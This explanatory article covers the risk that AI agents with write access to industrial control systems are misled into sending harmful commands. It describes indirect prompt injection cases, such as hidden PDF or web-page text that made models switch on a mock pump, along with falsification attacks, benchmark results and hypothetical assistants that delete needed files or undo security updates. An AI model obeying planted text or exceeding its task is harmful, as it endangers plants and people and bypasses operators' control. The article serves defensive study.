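# Securing industrial control systems against AI agents that hold valid write credentials

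## How industrial control systems decide which commands to obey

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, supervisory software and networks that runs an industrial operation such as a refinery, waterworks or bottling line. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Most industrial control systems carry out a command if it comes from an account or machine with the right to send it.

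That test worked well enough when the senders were trained people and programs they had written. Engineers have now begun to connect language models to control systems and give the models accounts with write access. A model with such an account can send a bad command with valid credentials, either by mistake or because it followed instructions that an outsider planted in a document it read.

In a hypothetical plant, steam heats a chemical reactor through a jacket around the vessel. The temperature setpoint, the value the controller tries to hold, is 50 °C. The operating procedure permits setpoints from 40 to 80 °C. If the reactor reaches 95 °C, a trip shuts off the steam. The trip is part of a safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, logic and actuators, separate from the controller, that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit.

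### From the screen to the valve

Suppose the operator wants the reactor at 55 °C. She uses a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the state of the process and has fields for changing it. The screen is part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software through which people watch a process and send commands to its controllers. SCADA software represents the plant as a list of tags, which are named values such as a temperature reading, a pump's on/off state or the reactor's setpoint. When she enters 55, the SCADA server sends a write, which is a command that changes a tag, a setpoint or a controller's program. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, the server normally polls the controllers for data at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as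 required.

The write arrives at a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that controls actuators, meaning the valves, motors and breakers that act on the process. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI agents can do with access to real PLCs, describes the cycle a PLC repeats, which engineers call a scan. The PLC reads sensor values and application data, evaluates its control logic using stored state and the operator's settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process responds, and the response becomes the input to the next scan. Depending on the process, each loop takes from milliseconds to minutes.

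For the reactor, a bare version of the calculation (again with invented numbers) might be:

valve opening = 30% + 4% × (setpoint − measured temperature)

When the reactor and the setpoint are both at 50 °C, the steam valve is 30 percent open. Raising the setpoint to 55 °C creates a difference of 5 degrees, so the valve opens to 50 percent. As the reactor warms, the difference shrinks and the valve moves back toward 30 percent. Real controllers usually add terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Without the accumulated-error term, the reactor in this example would settle somewhat below 55 °C. If the operator had entered 80, whether deliberately or by mistake, the formula would give 150 percent, and the valve would stay fully open until the reactor passed 62.5 °C.

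The PLC also keeps the setpoint in memory and uses it in every later scan until another write replaces it. A value written directly to the valve's output often lasts only until the control program recalculates it on its next pass. More generally, Zhou and colleagues point out that a PLC can accept a write that has no effect on the process, that the control logic overwrites, or that is too weak to sustain a physical effect.

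### Levels, and the walls between them

The operator's screen and the company's email should be on separate networks. The Purdue model, which T. J. Williams set out in the 1990s, is the usual guide for separating them. It sorts a company's machines into levels by their distance from the physical process. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

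| Level | What sits there | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The thermometer and the steam valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The SCADA software and the operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Email, purchasing, contractors' reports |

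Firewalls separate the levels. NIST recommends rules that allow connections only between neighboring levels, so a machine on Level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything on Levels 2, 1 or 0. Many plants add a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone, where the office and plant networks can exchange data without a direct connection. Some also install a data diode, hardware that lets data cross a network boundary in only one direction.

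*Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, published in April 2026 by four standards bodies that maintain industrial protocols (FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI), acknowledges that most large installations do not keep strictly to the layers in the table. Operators isolate some parts of the network and connect others freely, in some cases as far as the cloud. The barriers between layers also do nothing about traffic that starts on the inner side. NIST notes that conventional network security typically treats users who have passed the perimeter as "trusted" and often gives them broad access to whatever they can reach.

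According to CISA, companies have so far used language models mainly on Levels 4 and 5, at the top of the table, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Machine learning on the lower levels consists mainly of predictive models that spot anomalies or forecast maintenance. An agent that can change a setpoint needs a path to much lower levels than language models typically have.

### The operator whom the protocols assume

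Security was not a main aim for the designers of many industrial protocols, the agreed formats in which machines exchange messages. They relied on locked doors, closed networks and trustworthy operators. The four standards bodies expect the user to be a professional trained in process control who "always acts according to internal guidelines" and complies with safety requirements. This is usually a fair assumption about a shift operator, who has a supervisor and could be fired. Under IEC 62443, the international standard for securing industrial control systems, plants group their machines into zones, and designers may likewise assume that machines within one zone trust each other to the degree that the zone's security level requires.

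A basic Modbus write request contains a code for the type of operation, the number of a register in the controller's memory, and the new value. It has no field for a user name or password, so any device that can reach the controller's Modbus port can write to it. The controller cannot distinguish the SCADA server from a visitor's laptop.

The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) defines a secure version of the protocol, which wraps the original message, unchanged, in the same kind of encryption that protects web traffic. Client and server must each present a digital certificate, and the client's certificate can carry a role such as "Operator". On every request, the server checks whether that role may make that kind of request, using rules that each vendor or customer defines. If not, it returns an "illegal function" error. Adoption has been slow. *OT Security Notes* (2026),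 university course notes from Munich, attributes this to the limits of old devices, and plants do keep their controllers for a long time.

OPC UA, a newer protocol that works across vendors, has far more features for controlling which commands a device obeys. It presents a device as a tree of nodes, which can be variables such as the reactor's setpoint. The OPC Foundation defines a permission as the right to execute an operation, such as a read or a write, on a node. An administrator can let one user read the reactor's temperature and let another also write its setpoint. Users and programs must prove who they are before these permissions apply. These features protect against outsiders if the plant has switched them on. The four standards bodies recommend switching them on based on a risk assessment, but accept that some sites will disable features so that older devices can connect.

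What OPC UA's security model protects is the message and the right to send it. The OPC Foundation names eight objectives:

- authentication
- authorization
- confidentiality
- integrity
- non-repudiation, so that nobody can later deny having sent a message
- auditability
- availability
- a safeguard that keeps past traffic secret if someone steals a key later

Integrity means that the receiver gets exactly what the sender sent, whether or not the content is right. If an authorized user writes 80 to the reactor when the batch needs 50, the command still satisfies all eight criteria.

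Engineers can program limits into a controller, and many controllers have them, but only where someone thought to add them. The reactor's PLC could refuse any setpoint outside 40 to 80 °C. In the hypothetical plant, the operator knows this range from the operating procedure, but nobody has programmed it into the PLC. Even if they had, the PLC would still accept the 80 °C setpoint that ruins the batch.

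### What an agent is, and how it sends a command

A large language model is a program that predicts how a given text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it can only produce text. An agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. An ordinary program around the model finds each tool call in the model's output, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input.

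The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, is a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools, including tools that read and write tags. Before MCP, each new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the program around the model requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, its parameters and usually a plain-language description. To set the reactor to 55 °C, the model outputs the name of a writing tool with the tag and the value as arguments, and the program forwards these to the server. The server logs in to the control system with the account the plant has given it and sends the write. The command then takes the same route as the operator's, through the same scan to the same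 valve.

Several choices in the MCP specification matter more when a tool controls a reactor than when it edits a calendar. Tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Servers must validate their inputs and have access controls, but whoever writes the server decides what counts as a valid temperature. When a server rejects a value as out of range, the specification recommends showing the error to the model so that it can adjust the value and retry. This is useful for a mistyped date, but less clearly so for a steam valve setting. MCP also has no sessions and handles each call independently, so an engineer who wants the server to catch ten small increases in a row has to build a separate way to track earlier calls.

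In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) connected an AI agent to a Siemens PLC. The agent had three tools: one to read a variable, one to write it, and one to adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The model's standing instructions contained a dictionary of the machine's variables and a list of server addresses and credentials. The researchers gave 50 commands, such as raising the motor speed by 30, to each of five models. Each model carried out between 45 and 49 of them correctly.

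The failures occurred without an attacker. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 passed the tool 10 instead of −10, which raised the speed setting. GPT-5 nano interpreted an instruction to "drop" the speed by 5 as setting it to 5. One of the open-weight models ran the same tool twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. GPT-5 mini lost its only point for asking the user to confirm, which the researchers had chosen to count as an error. These models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably make fewer such mistakes. Still, each wrong value was a well-formed write from an authorized client, and the PLC accepted it. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that safety levels or human approval could be added to the approach, which they went on to install on a working spray-coating machine.

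### One stream of text

Language models add a weakness to automation because of how they take in text. The plant's standing instructions, the operator's request, a contractor's report and the last tool result all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers insert tags to mark where each part begins and its role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a tool-output tag is supposed to mean the model should use the content but never obey it. They found that models do not track these tags reliably and tend to infer a passage's source from how it sounds. A sentence in a report that is phrased like a user's request can therefore gain a user's authority.

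For years, attackers could type database commands into web forms and have the database run them, because it treated the data as instructions. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix may ever exist for language models, because inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate into using them.

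The resulting attack is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them although its user never gave them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The attacker needs no access to the AI system, only a way to get text in front of it. A model may still read the planted line and carry on with its task, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, separates the presence of an injection from its success.

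In the example plant, the text might be in a contractor's report that the agent opens while preparing the next batch. If the agent follows it and writes 80 °C to the setpoint, the PLC receives the same account, tag and value as it would from an operator with good reason to choose 80 °C.

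## How text in a document becomes a command to equipment

The contractor's report in the example plant is invented, but a pseudonymous blogger, veganmosfet, has run a close equivalent. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, published on veganmosfet's OT security blog in July 2025, describes how a PDF attached to an email led an AI assistant to switch on a pump in a mock control system.

### A salary request that starts a pump

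The blogger had downloaded an open-source MCP server that connects an assistant to WinCC V8, a SCADA product from Siemens. The server can read and write tags. The blogger built a small mock-up to stand in for a real WinCC installation. The assistant was Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4 on the free plan.

In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant to work with the SCADA system and to do ordinary office tasks. The engineer receives an email with a PDF attached and asks the assistant for a summary. The PDF looks like a routine request for a raise, but its last sentence is in tiny white letters on the white page, so a person reading it doesn't see them. The blogger also encoded the sentence so that it did not look like English. Software that extracts text from a PDF reads characters regardless of their color, so the model receives the hidden sentence with the rest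 of the text.

The model decoded the sentence, an instruction to turn on the pump through the WinCC tool. It wrote a normal summary of the salary request and then called the tool. Claude Desktop would normally have asked the engineer for permission first, but the engineer, tired of such requests, had already clicked "always accept", so no request appeared and the write went through.

The write itself was valid, as in the reactor example. veganmosfet concludes that the MCP server has no bug and that the fault lies in how agents handle untrusted text. That seems right, though it also mattered that one assistant had access to both the mailbox and the write tool. The programmer Simon Willison has warned of a "lethal trifecta" that lets attackers steal information through agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. As veganmosfet points out, starting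 a pump required only malicious text and an agent able to act on it.

The blogger's mock-up had no machines attached, so the pump that ran in the wrong phase and the several damaged machines in the story are fictional.

### Six models and the same pump

One success with one model could be a fluke. In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (November 2025), veganmosfet tested six models with a simple home-made agent that could fetch web pages, read files and use the tools of a new SCADA mock-up. The mock-up had a handful of tags, including a pump's on/off state, a flow rate and a tank level. This time the text was hidden in a web page in transparent letters, and the user asked the agent to fetch or summarize the page.

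The agent had two written safeguards. Its standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the write tool's description included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. Neither could stop a write, because the agent had no permission checks and would run any tool call the model produced.

One hidden text worked on all four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They ranged from a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to MiniMax-M2 with 230 billion. The text presented the write as the way to recover from an error and included an invented exchange in which the user had already agreed. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking partly by how a passage sounds. The blogger also printed the raw input that the smallest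 model received during a harmless test. The tool's result was inside a block marked as the user's turn, and only an inner pair of tags showed that it came from a tool.

OpenAI's models took more work. GPT-4o switched on the pump after the blogger wrote a new text that presented the write as part of a game. GPT-5, which the blogger says refuses to write without explicit permission, set the tag only after being given a more elaborate puzzle. When the blogger complained, GPT-5 apologized and offered to switch the pump back off.

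These results show only that the attack is possible, and the evidence is fairly weak. The blogger reports a success for each model but not the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The remark that "reliable payloads" for GPT-5 would take more time suggests that the published one did not work every time. The blogger also knew the name of the pump's tag and put it in the hidden text. An outsider attacking a real plant might not know the name, although the mock-up, like many real servers, had a tool that lists every tag.

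Here too, "worked" means only that a value changed in a small program. Zhou and colleagues told the agents in their own tests that only feedback from the process can show a physical effect, and veganmosfet's mock-up had no process to provide that feedback.

In a third test, on November 30, 2025, the same blogger connected the mock-up to n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, and hid a plain one-sentence instruction in a web page (veganmosfet, 2025, *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*). The open-weight model GLM-4.6 did not follow the instruction. It reported the sentence as part of the page's content, took it for an automation specification, and asked the user whether to carry it out, noting that this would control real equipment. A user who had seen only the visible page would have learned from this that something was odd. A more elaborate text then worked on "most" open models and on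 GPT-4o, and another worked on GPT-5, but the blogger again gave no counts.

### When the document changes a number

Instead of making the agent call a tool, an attacker may only need to corrupt a figure that a person or another program later enters. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026) tested this on industrial paperwork.

The researchers, at Purdue University, gave five language models six kinds of writing job:

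- turning a product datasheet into a standard digital record
- summarizing the hazards in a chemical safety sheet
- writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting data from suppliers' offers
- writing quality-control reports
- classifying goods for customs

They made up five source documents for each job and checked by hand that these looked realistic. They then added malicious instructions, either at a random place in the document or at the end of the prompt. The five types of instruction told the model to abandon part of its task, leave something out, falsify a fact, break the required format or leak information. A program scored each output by searching for signs that the model had complied.

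Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1 percent) succeeded. Instructions succeeded 73.2 percent of the time when placed at the end of the prompt and 57.0 percent when placed inside the document. The lower figure is more relevant to a plant, since an outside author controls the document but usually not the prompt.

Compliance varied widely around the average, depending on the model. Three small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, complied in 84 to 90 percent of trials. GPT-4o complied in 55.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in 10.7 percent. The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so its exact version is unclear. A plant that used only the Claude model would face a much smaller problem than the average suggests.

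Claude accepted 45 percent of the falsifications, but at most 5 percent of each of the other four types of attack. GPT-4o accepted all of the falsifications. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like normal work because it marks a figure as wrong and gives a new one, and people routinely ask these models to make such corrections. An instruction to ignore the rules is much easier to recognize as an attack.

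Falsification also succeeded most often on maintenance work orders, which a plant agent might read next. It worked there in 97 percent of trials across all models. In the example plant, suppose a contractor's note contains the false claim that the recipe's 50 °C is out of date and should be 80. A model in the maintenance office copies 80 into the work order, and the agent that receives it writes 80 as the setpoint. A defense that looks for planted commands would find nothing at that stage, because the work order contains only a wrong number and no hidden instruction.

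The study has limits as evidence about plants. Its models produced documents and had no equipment to command. The sources were plain text files, so a person reading them could have seen the added lines. The scoring was also mechanical. In one trial, Claude flagged a suspicious passage, but its warning included the confidential reference number that it should have left out. In another, it kept a quoted price at the real $11,040 despite an instruction to change it to one cent, and noted the attempt.

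### What a plant agent reads, and who can write it

How exposed an agent is depends largely on who can put words in front of it. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, a paper on agents for electricity grids, lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm annotations among the untrusted text in a control center. Rafy's example is a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded power line in order to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is perfectly well formed, and it could overload other lines or cut off part of the network. (The paper also gives an unsafe-action rate of 84.2 percent, which is easy to misread. Rafy set a random generator to propose unsafe actions with a probability of 0.84 in order to test a defense. No language model took part.)

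Logs are less safe than they look, because the machines that write them often record what strangers send. The attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) has no credentials and no access to the internal network, and only needs to send traffic to a public-facing service. The service logs part of that traffic, and a model later reads the log.

The table below lists typical sources a plant agent reads, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for an outsider to reach. Permissions differ from plant to plant.

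| What the agent reads | Who normally writes it | How an outsider's words could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Anyone who has the address | By sending a message |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site | By publishing a page or posting on one |
| Logs | Devices and software | By sending traffic that a public-facing service records |
| Tickets | Staff, contractors, sometimes customers | Through a request form or a forwarded email |
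| Vendor manuals, datasheets and advisories | Manufacturers and distributors | By breaking into the vendor's systems or imitating the vendor |
| Work orders | Planners, technicians, contractors | Through a contractor's note that someone copies into the order |
| Procedures | Engineers with editing rights | Through a draft revision that appears to come from a vendor |
| Equipment and tag descriptions | Engineers and the firms that installed the system | Through the files that an installer supplies |
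| Alarm notes | Operators on shift | Through text that an operator pastes in, or a stolen account |
| Output of other agents | Another model | Through anything that the other model has read |

Almost nobody who can write the text an agent reads has permission to change the reactor's setpoint. A plant may let any contractor add a note to a work order, because a note used to have no effect until a person read it and decided what to do. If an agent with write access reads the note, the contractor has some chance of changing the setpoint through what the note says.

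Restricting who may edit each kind of document gives limited protection, because people and software copy text between documents. When an operator pastes a vendor's email into an alarm note, text from one of the least trusted sources enters one of the most trusted, under the operator's name.

The closest measurement for this kind of material comes from office-type computer networks. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 scenarios in which an agent helps run a network. The agent receives a genuine task from an operator and one piece of working text, such as a ticket note, an alert, a log excerpt or a passage from a runbook (a book of standard procedures). It then picks one tool. Most of the tools are harmless, such as those that fetch logs or open a ticket, but one changes the configuration of network equipment.

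Eighty of the scenarios contained an attack. In half of these, the text directly told the agent to ignore policy or skip approval. The other half were closer to what a busy control room might see, such as a claim that a manager had already approved the change, an "emergency" update to the runbook, or an urgent notice from a vendor. The attacker could write such claims but could not access the separate system that records real approvals. Without defenses, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of 240 trials.

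That figure needs the same caution as the one from Purdue. Shayoni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the same three small models that did worst in the study by Watson and colleagues. In both studies, these models were easy to steer. Neither result is much evidence about the strongest models, but a plant might still choose models of this size because they can run on its own hardware without an internet connection.

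### Tests on newer models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and a setting closer to a plant. It simulated a nuclear power station's control room in text, with language models in all five jobs. A senior operator had the final say, others ran the reactor and turbine sides or did minor field work, and an advisor reviewed decisions. The attacker, also a language model, could send messages for up to ten turns and saw a short summary of the effects after each turn.

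The messages resembled several entries in the table. They posed as notices from a regulator, work requests from outside, notes from management, vendor advisories, draft procedures or the output of a helper agent. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, which the simulator tracked by its own rules.

The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Success rates ranged from 8.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12.1 percent for Gemma 4 26B, with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-35B at 11.4 percent. No attack succeeded against all four models, but 50 succeeded against at least one. These results and veganmosfet's experience with GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that text that fools one model often fails on another, which gives an advantage to an attacker who knows which model a plant uses.

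In a separate, larger set of runs, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and succeeded in 23.7 percent of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5. The 149 replayed attacks were a curated selection, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is consistent with recorded attacks understating what an adaptive attacker can do. Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective approach in these runs, with success rates of 37.8 and 54.2 percent, respectively.

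Lee and colleagues describe their plant as an abstract text simulator, so the results concern the agents' behavior under pressure, not reactor physics. They ran each model with a single random seed. Two of the four models were small, cheap ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a utility might well pay for better ones.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small test of two assistants in use in late 2026, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Howard gave both a PDF of an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The page showed five questions, but its text layer contained a sixth that no reader could see. Both assistants noticed something peculiar about the document, and both solved the sixth problem anyway. Solving an extra equation does no harm, and the same assistants might well have balked at operating a pump. But the first step of the 2025 demonstration, in which invisible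 text in a PDF changes what the assistant does, still worked sixteen months later.

None of these tests gave the strongest models of late 2026 a set of plant tools and measured how often planted text led to a write. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a November paper on agents in electricity grids, includes few security tests of any kind in its overview of earlier work. Besides NRT-Bench, it mentions studies of false data in the inputs of smart-grid models and of agents that plan attacks on an industrial testbed. It also mentions Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in OT that the U.S. Department of Energy announced in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Stormbreaker lets a utility change one part of a setup at a time, such as the model, the instructions or the tools, and make a task harder until the agent fails. The missing measurement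 needs this sort of equipment, but the July announcement included no results on injection.

### The record of real incidents

As of early December 2026, no news report or research paper appears to describe an outsider using planted text to make a plant's own agent send a harmful command. Incident databases may hold cases that neither has covered.

Indirect prompt injection happens outside industrial plants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Payments are an obvious first target because a successful injection pays the attacker directly.

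Attackers are also using their own AI tools against industrial equipment. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens S7 controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The attackers were searching the internet for exposed PLCs and preparing AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring software. They had not turned a plant's own AI assistant against it.

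The clean record is only mildly reassuring. CISA reports that companies use language models mostly on the business levels of the network, which implies that few agents can yet write to a controller, so there has been little to attack. An incident could also be hard to recognize, because the SCADA log would look much as it does after an operator's mistake. To tell the two apart, investigators would need a record of what the agent had read just before the write. A company that did identify an incident might not report it. In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, including how to report them, but all ten are voluntary, as Townsend (2026) noted in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

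## The case for relying on existing access controls and network zones

One view is that AI agents are simply another kind of user, and that plants should secure them with the practices they already apply to people and programs. A well-run plant would give a new contractor an account, restrict what the account could reach, and log its use. The agent that veganmosfet built ran every tool call the model produced, which is more freedom than such a plant would give the contractor.

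Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, makes much the same argument in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies point out that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT. They conclude that organizations should secure agents within their existing frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline.

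Relying on existing access controls and network zones appeals to plants because nobody has to predict what the model will do. A firewall rule has the same effect whether someone tricked the agent, stole its password or gave it an instruction that it misread. Plant engineers have also used network separation for decades and know how it fails, and nobody has that experience with language models yet.

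### What the controls block at the reactor

Under IEC 62443, a zone is a group of machines with the same security requirements and similar exposure to risk. A conduit is a communication path that connects zones and enforces rules on what may pass. The plant's owner assesses the risk to each zone and conduit, assigns it a security level from 1 to 4, and applies the controls that level requires.

Machines within a zone may trust each other, so the agent should not share a zone with the reactor's PLC. Suppose the engineers put the agent and its MCP server in their own zone, with a single conduit to the SCADA server. A firewall on the conduit passes OPC UA messages from the MCP server and drops everything else, so the agent cannot send a Modbus write directly to the PLC.

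Zero trust goes further. Under this approach, being inside the network earns a user nothing: the system checks each request against the user's identity and circumstances, and defenders assume that an intruder has already got in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which several other US departments co-wrote, warns against copying office versions of zero trust into plants, where equipment is old and often cannot stop for changes. Several of its recommendations suit an agent well:

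- **Permissions for individual tags.** The agent's OPC UA role, a named set of permissions, could let it read the whole reactor but write only the setpoint. This is an application of least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the rights its job requires.
- **Jump hosts.** A jump host is a hardened machine in the buffer network through which all remote connections must pass. It can demand a login and record the session even if the PLC behind it can do neither. In its December 2025 principles, CISA advises sending new AI connections through the jump hosts or buffer network that a plant already has.
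- **Just-in-time access.** The plant grants a privilege only when someone needs it, and only for a short time. Plants often do this for vendors who connect remotely to carry out maintenance.
- **Separate office and plant logins.** A stolen email password should not open anything in the control room.

| Control | What it blocks in the example plant | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Zone and conduit | A Modbus write sent directly to the PLC, or any message to the safety system | A write through the SCADA server |
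| Role limited to one tag | A write to the steam valve, a pump or another reactor | A write to the setpoint |
| Jump host | A connection from an unknown machine | A session that the agent opened correctly |
| Credential valid from 6:00 to 6:30 | A write at any other time | A write while the agent prepares the batch |
| Separate office and plant logins | An attempt to enter the SCADA system with an office password | Use of the agent's own plant login |

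Together these controls would block most of what an attacker could do through the agent. They would also contain many of the agent's own mistakes, such as a write to the wrong pump.

Many plants could not apply all of these controls. According to CISA, most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, and older systems may support only coarse roles. If the SCADA software offers just "view" and "operate", an agent that needs to change one setpoint can change all of them. The plant then has to add the missing restriction above the old equipment, for example in a gateway.

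### The confused deputy

Suppose the plant has every control in the table. At 6:10 the agent opens the contractor's report, follows the planted instruction and calls its write tool with a setpoint of 80 °C. Its credential is valid for another 20 minutes, and it has an open session on the jump host. The firewall passes the message because the MCP server sent it to the SCADA server in the permitted protocol. The agent's role allows it to write the setpoint. The request passes every check, because the agent did send it and is allowed to make it. The person who planted the instruction has no account and is never checked.

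Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, a term David C adapted for language models. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to a company's devices. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* reports that CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, calls for access tokens that identify both the agent and the user it is acting for. Such tokens are a good defense against the insider, because a system that received one could determine that the insider had no right to delete logs and refuse the request.

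The same token would offer little protection at the reactor, because it would identify the agent and the engineer who asked it to prepare the batch, and she is entitled to change the setpoint. It would not identify the contractor, who supplied a document but never made a request. More frequent checks have a similar limit. ASD's ACSC warns that a system that checks permissions only at startup may act on an approval that is no longer valid. Checking at every call would catch an expired credential, but it would allow the planted write at 6:10 as readily as a legitimate one at 6:05.

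A defender of existing practice could reply that people also fall for forged work orders, and plants accept that risk. But according to ADAPT, assigning a role to a person assumes that the person will interpret the context before acting. An operator who read in a contractor's report that she should raise the reactor to 80 °C would probably ask someone about it, and she would not see an instruction hidden in white text on a white page. Some models do stop and ask, as GLM-4.6 did in one of veganmosfet's tests, but they don't do so reliably.

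Access controls therefore limit the damage. In the example, the attacker can change only one setpoint on one reactor for half an hour. A plant might reasonably accept that risk if the worst result is a lost batch, but it would need further safeguards if a wrong value could injure someone.

The agencies that favor existing frameworks also recommend limits on how AI is used. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and they acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. In its December principles, CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

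### Intruders with the vendors' own software

Human attackers have also used ordinary engineering tools to send commands that a PLC accepted. Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted PLCs in US government facilities, water systems and energy companies, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A, 2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other agencies.

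The intruders ran the manufacturers' own programming software on rented servers and connected to PLCs exposed to the internet. The software included Rockwell's Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure Control Expert and Siemens' TIA Portal. They copied the controllers' project files, which contain the control program and its settings, and changed or deleted some of the logic. They also altered the data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the intruders' version of the program kept the logic the downstream process needed but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. In a few cases the campaign interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

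The advisory only partly supports a comparison to the confused deputy with a human attacker. It confirms that the attackers used legitimate engineering software but does not mention valid or stolen credentials. The July update calls the PLCs "misconfigured", and in the original April version the FBI described an "accepted connection" to controllers that lacked sufficient security controls. The controllers were open to anyone with the right software, so the attackers did not have to fool anyone.

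If anything, the campaign supports established practice. The agencies advise owners to take PLCs off the public internet, put a gateway with multifactor authentication in front of them, and turn the physical switch on the controller to "run", which prevents remote changes to the program. Those measures would probably have stopped most of the intrusions. For a plant whose controllers are on the open internet, taking them off is a higher priority than defending its agent against clever attacks.

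Attackers who steal logins are a closer match to an injected agent. In the zero-trust guide, CISA describes how groups such as Volt Typhoon take credentials from a company's office network. If the plant shares those credentials, intruders can use them to enter the control system. Once inside, they can use the operator screens and vendor tools already there, a technique called living off the land, so that their activity resembles normal operation. An injected agent's activity also appears as ordinary commands from a legitimate account, but its attacker doesn't have to steal credentials because the agent already holds them.

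### Agents that nobody approved

The discussion so far has assumed that the plant knows about its agent and chose the agent's account. An agent might also arrive without the plant's knowledge. An engineer might install an assistant on a laptop to summarize logs or automate reports, or an update might add one to an approved office program. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology, points out that such an assistant works within the session of whoever is logged in. If the engineer can open SCADA screens and remote access portals, so can the assistant.

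The piece describes two hypothetical accidents. In one, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up a slow laptop, and it deletes large, apparently unused files. Some of these, on a shared network drive, contain production records the plant needs for compliance reviews. In the other, a technician loses her connection to a remote engineering system after a software update. The assistant advises her to reverse the update, which restores the connection but reopens the security hole the update had closed.

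An assistant on an engineering workstation could have far more authority than the reactor agent with its single setpoint, because such a workstation typically has the software for reprogramming controllers. The assistant would also have no role of its own for the plant to restrict.

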